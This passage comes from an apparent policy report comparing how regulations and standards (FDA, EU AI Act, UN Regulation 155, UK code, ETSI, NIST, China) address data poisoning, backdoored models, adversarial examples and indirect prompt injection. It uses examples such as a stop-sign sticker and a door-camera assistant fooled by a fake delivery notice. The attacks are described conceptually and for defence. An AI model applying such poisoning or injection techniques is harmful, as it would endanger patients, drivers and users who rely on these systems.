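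Fuzz testing is good at finding files that crash a program, but it is unlikely to find an adversarial example, because the altered scan is still a valid file. A manufacturer that ran only the two minimum tests could therefore miss the attack the draft calls evasion, unless its penetration testers knew how to attack a model.

Another part of the draft asks for information that would help against model poisoning. A manufacturer that started from a pre-trained model should state how it obtained the model and which dataset it was trained on. The final test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. The FDA suggests at least three geographically diverse clinical sites in the US as one suitable arrangement. Independent test data makes it harder for one dishonest hospital to corrupt both the training and the test, but it would probably not reveal a backdoor.

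Some of the draft's suggested controls suit their threats better than others. Hashes and data validation address poisoning directly. The draft also recommends adversarial training against poisoning, but this training usually prepares a model for altered inputs, not corrupted training data. Watermarks are listed as a control against forged data. They can help prove who owns a model, but they don't keep forged data out of it.

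The draft recommends that manufacturers use adversarial training and strict input checks against evasion, and explain how they manage any loss of accuracy. That loss could easily outweigh the benefit. Suppose the scan reader checks 10,000 patients with tumours each year, and adversarial training raises the share of tumours it misses from 5% to 6%. It would then miss 100 more tumours a year. The training would be worthwhile only if the manufacturer expected it to prevent more harm than that, and the attack may never happen. Restricting who can alter scans on the hospital's network might protect patients without reducing accuracy.

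### Whether the draft is final

By early October 2026, the FDA had not finalised its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. A year earlier, the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put the final version on the B-list, which covers documents that the agency's device centre publishes if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the top priorities for the following 12 months. The final version could change the draft's list of threats. It would not bind manufacturers, but any that ignored it would have to convince reviewers in some other way.

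Manufacturers already pay attention to the list. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* discusses it alongside AAMI CR515:2025, an industry document with detailed advice on threat modelling for medical devices that use machine learning.

Rules for medical devices that use generative AI are further behind. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA's paper proposes examining these devices somewhat like human clinicians, first by testing their knowledge and safe behaviour and then by gathering evidence from realistic clinical use, because nobody can test every possible question. That seems a sensible way to catch ordinary mistakes, but a backdoored model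 could pass the same examination. The paper also notes that many devices rely on outside models whose training data the device maker can't inspect. The camera company has the same problem with its assistant.

### Repairing an authorised model

The FDA traditionally reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that retrains the scan reader to remove a blind spot may therefore need another authorisation before it can give hospitals the fix. The FDA generally doesn't ask for a new submission when a change only strengthens security, but retraining usually affects medical performance too.

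A predetermined change control plan can avoid the delay. The manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan with the original device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. It makes sense to include security repairs from the start, because a plan that covers only retraining on scans from new hospitals might not cover removing a backdoor.

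Someone has to notice the problem first. The draft asks for a plan to monitor performance after the sale, but the FDA generally doesn't require one for devices cleared as equivalent to an existing product, which is the route most AI devices take. Even with a plan, monitoring average accuracy would be slow to detect an attack on a handful of patients.

### Medical devices in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. They must also specify the minimum IT security measures for running it, such as protection against unauthorised access. A separate regulation sets similar requirements for laboratory tests. Official guidance from 2019 explains the cybersecurity requirements, but the regulations do not mention data poisoning, backdoors or adversarial examples.

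The AI Act fills this gap for many devices. Medical device law is on the Act's list of product laws, so an AI device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it. Most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients needs such an assessment. Article 15, which expressly lists attacks on models, would therefore apply to the scan reader once the duties for AI in listed products begin in August 2028. Article 15 would not cover a simple device that its maker may assess alone, but that device would still have to meet the general security requirement.

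In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list, where the Act's requirements apply only indirectly. Device makers would then have no direct duty that specifically mentions data poisoning, unless the Commission added one to the medical device rules.

### UN Regulation 155

Cars are already in that other part of the list, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. Their main cybersecurity rule is UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Other countries, including Japan, also use it.

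A vehicle manufacturer first has to show an approval authority that it has a cybersecurity management system, a set of processes for finding and handling risks during development, production and use. The certificate for this system lasts up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer then identifies the critical parts and assesses the risks to them, including risks from suppliers. It applies proportionate protections and tests whether they work. The authority checks the documents and tests samples. After the sale, the manufacturer has to monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

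An annex lists threats and protections. It covers corrupted updates, malicious software and unauthorised changes to the settings of important functions, but doesn't mention AI. Replacing the weights of a car's sign detector would still clearly be a cyberattack of this kind. Poisoned training data is less obvious, since the attacker may never touch a car, but the manufacturer's duty to manage risks during development and from suppliers should cover it.

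### Whether a sticker on a sign is a cyberattack

Suppose someone puts a sticker with a calculated pattern on a stop sign, and a car fails to stop even though nobody has accessed its computers. The regulation defines cybersecurity as the protection of vehicles and their functions from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A stop sign is not such a component, so one could argue that the definition doesn't cover the sticker.

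The annex weakens that argument. Its list of physical attacks includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to fool a sensor on the gearbox. The magnet does not break into any computer either. Shining a laser into the car's camera seems similar. With the sticker, the camera correctly records what is there, and the model makes the error. But the model runs on an electronic component, and the attacker designed the sticker to make that component fail.

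The alternative is to treat the missed sign as a safety fault. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when a detector misses a sign in low sunlight. It leaves security threats to other standards. The sticker attack may go untested if the security team excludes it because nobody hacked the car and the safety team excludes it because the sticker was malicious.

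A deliberate pattern probably belongs in the risk assessment under Regulation 155, and dirt or a branch that happens to have the same effect probably belongs under safety, though the regulation doesn't expressly settle this. A manufacturer would do best to test both together, because the car needs the same improvement whether the cause is malicious or accidental.

Even on this reading, the regulation sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed. An authority could accept the few failures that Wang and colleagues found in their traffic-sign study as a remaining risk, or it could demand a repair. The regulation requires the manufacturer to keep up with new threats, so the manufacturer should at least reassess its own models when attacks are published.

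The United States does not apply Regulation 155. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the US road safety agency's cybersecurity best practices are voluntary. China has its own mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and covers AI in any product. It gives data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as reasons why AI needs its own code. The text often uses "shall", as in the first principle, which is copied in AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. The word marks what an organisation has to do to follow the code, as opposed to what the code only recommends, but it creates no legal duty.

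| Subject | Main duties under the code |
|---|---|
| Data | Check and clean training data, and repeat this when a model learns from user feedback. Protect the data from unauthorised access. Record where public data came from and how the model uses it. |
| Models | Keep an inventory and track versions. Publish hashes so that recipients can verify a model. Re-evaluate models from others before using them, and justify the use of poorly documented ones. Repeat security tests after major updates. |
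| Inputs | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. Limit how fast outsiders can query it. Give it only the permissions it needs. Log its use and look for unusual behaviour. |

The code calls for records as well as checks because developers are likely to discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. For the camera company, the duty to re-evaluate the university group's weights would be the most demanding, because backdoors are so hard to detect.

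DSIT (2025), the UK's technology ministry, said from the start that it would submit the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI first issued a technical specification, TS 104 223. It has 13 core principles, divided into 72 more detailed ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The European standard, EN 304 223, followed in December 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also builds on earlier guidelines by the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

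ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) closely resembles the code. It has 13 principles for the design, development, deployment, maintenance and disposal of AI systems, including principles on securing the supply chain and documenting data, models and prompts. Its introduction repeats the code's list of AI risks almost word for word.

The more important difference is that a hospital or city could require the ETSI standard in a contract and ask for proof, because a companion specification describes how to assess whether a system meets it. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones, but companies can still ignore it unless a law or contract requires it.

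ETSI states that the standard is not designed for academics who build AI systems only for research and never deploy them. The camera company can't rely on the university group having followed the standard, because the group might think this exclusion applies to its detector, even though the detector's weights ended up in a commercial camera.

In the UK, the camera must also comply with a law on connected consumer products that bans universal default passwords and requires manufacturers to accept vulnerability reports and state how long they will provide security updates. The camera could meet all three requirements and still be tricked into opening the door by a fake delivery notice.

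### Federal guidance in the United States

Outside sectors such as medicine, US federal guidance on model security is mostly voluntary. NIST has been developing control overlays, which select security controls from its general catalogue and adapt them to a particular kind of system. Its August 2025 plan covers generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The door camera's detector would fall under the overlay for predictive AI, and its assistant probably under the one for single agents.

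Federal agencies already have to apply controls from the catalogue to their own systems, so an overlay could become a practical requirement for them and, through contracts, for their suppliers. The camera company would have no such obligation when it sold to households.

The preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity AI Profile*, from December 2025, is broader and covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and attackers who use AI. It describes results an organisation should achieve, while the overlays are meant to specify controls. Neither creates a general duty for private companies.

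In May 2025, US agencies including CISA, the NSA and the FBI published joint guidance on AI data security with partners from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It covers the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which inputs gradually diverge from the training data. The agencies recommend tracking where data came from, checking hashes, signing changes to datasets and limiting access. They also warn about the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues described, which exploit lapsed domains and the timing of Wikipedia snapshots.

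This guidance would help the camera company with the detector's pictures, but much less with the assistant.

### China's standards for generative AI

China regulates generative AI through a binding measure from 2023 and technical standards that explain how to meet it. The measure applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. It requires lawful training data and makes providers responsible for the content their services generate. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

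The main standard, GB/T 45654-2025, developed from a 2024 technical document and took effect in November 2025. The letter T marks it as recommended, not mandatory. Two further standards cover data labelling and the data used for pre-training and fine-tuning. Following these standards is the obvious way to prepare for the security assessment, so they carry more weight than their voluntary status suggests.

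"Security" has a broader meaning in these standards than in most of the documents above. Much of the testing concerns whether training data or answers contain content that is illegal in China. A check for banned content would not catch an ordinary porch picture with the wrong label or a false statement about a courier company. The 2024 document also tells providers to look for backdoors in their development tools and to monitor inputs for injection, backdoor and adversarial attacks. These standards would not cover the door camera's detector, because it generates no content.

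### Comparison of the rules

In the table, "general" means that a rule covers the attack through a broader duty without naming it.

| Rule | Poisoned data | Tampered models | Manipulated inputs | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Named in a recital | General | Adversarial attacks named in a recital | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Named | Names altered pre-trained components | Names adversarial examples, not prompt injection | Yes, for high-risk systems once the duties begin |
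| EU medical device law | General | General | General | Yes |
| US section 524B | General | General | General | Yes, for cyber devices |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Named | Names backdoors | Names evasion, not prompt injection | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | General | General | Names sensor manipulation; altered signs unclear | Yes, where countries apply it |
| UK code | Named | General | Names adversarial attacks and indirect prompt injection | No |
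| ETSI EN 304 223 | Named | General | Names adversarial attacks and indirect prompt injection | No, unless a law or contract requires it |
| NIST overlays and AI profile | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not for private companies in general |
| 2025 joint guidance on AI data | Named | Limited, because it focuses on data | Limited, because it focuses on data | No |
| China's 2023 measure | General | General | General | Yes, for public generative services |
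| China's generative AI standards | Mostly checks for illegal content | Names backdoors | Names injection and adversarial attacks | No, but useful for the required assessment |
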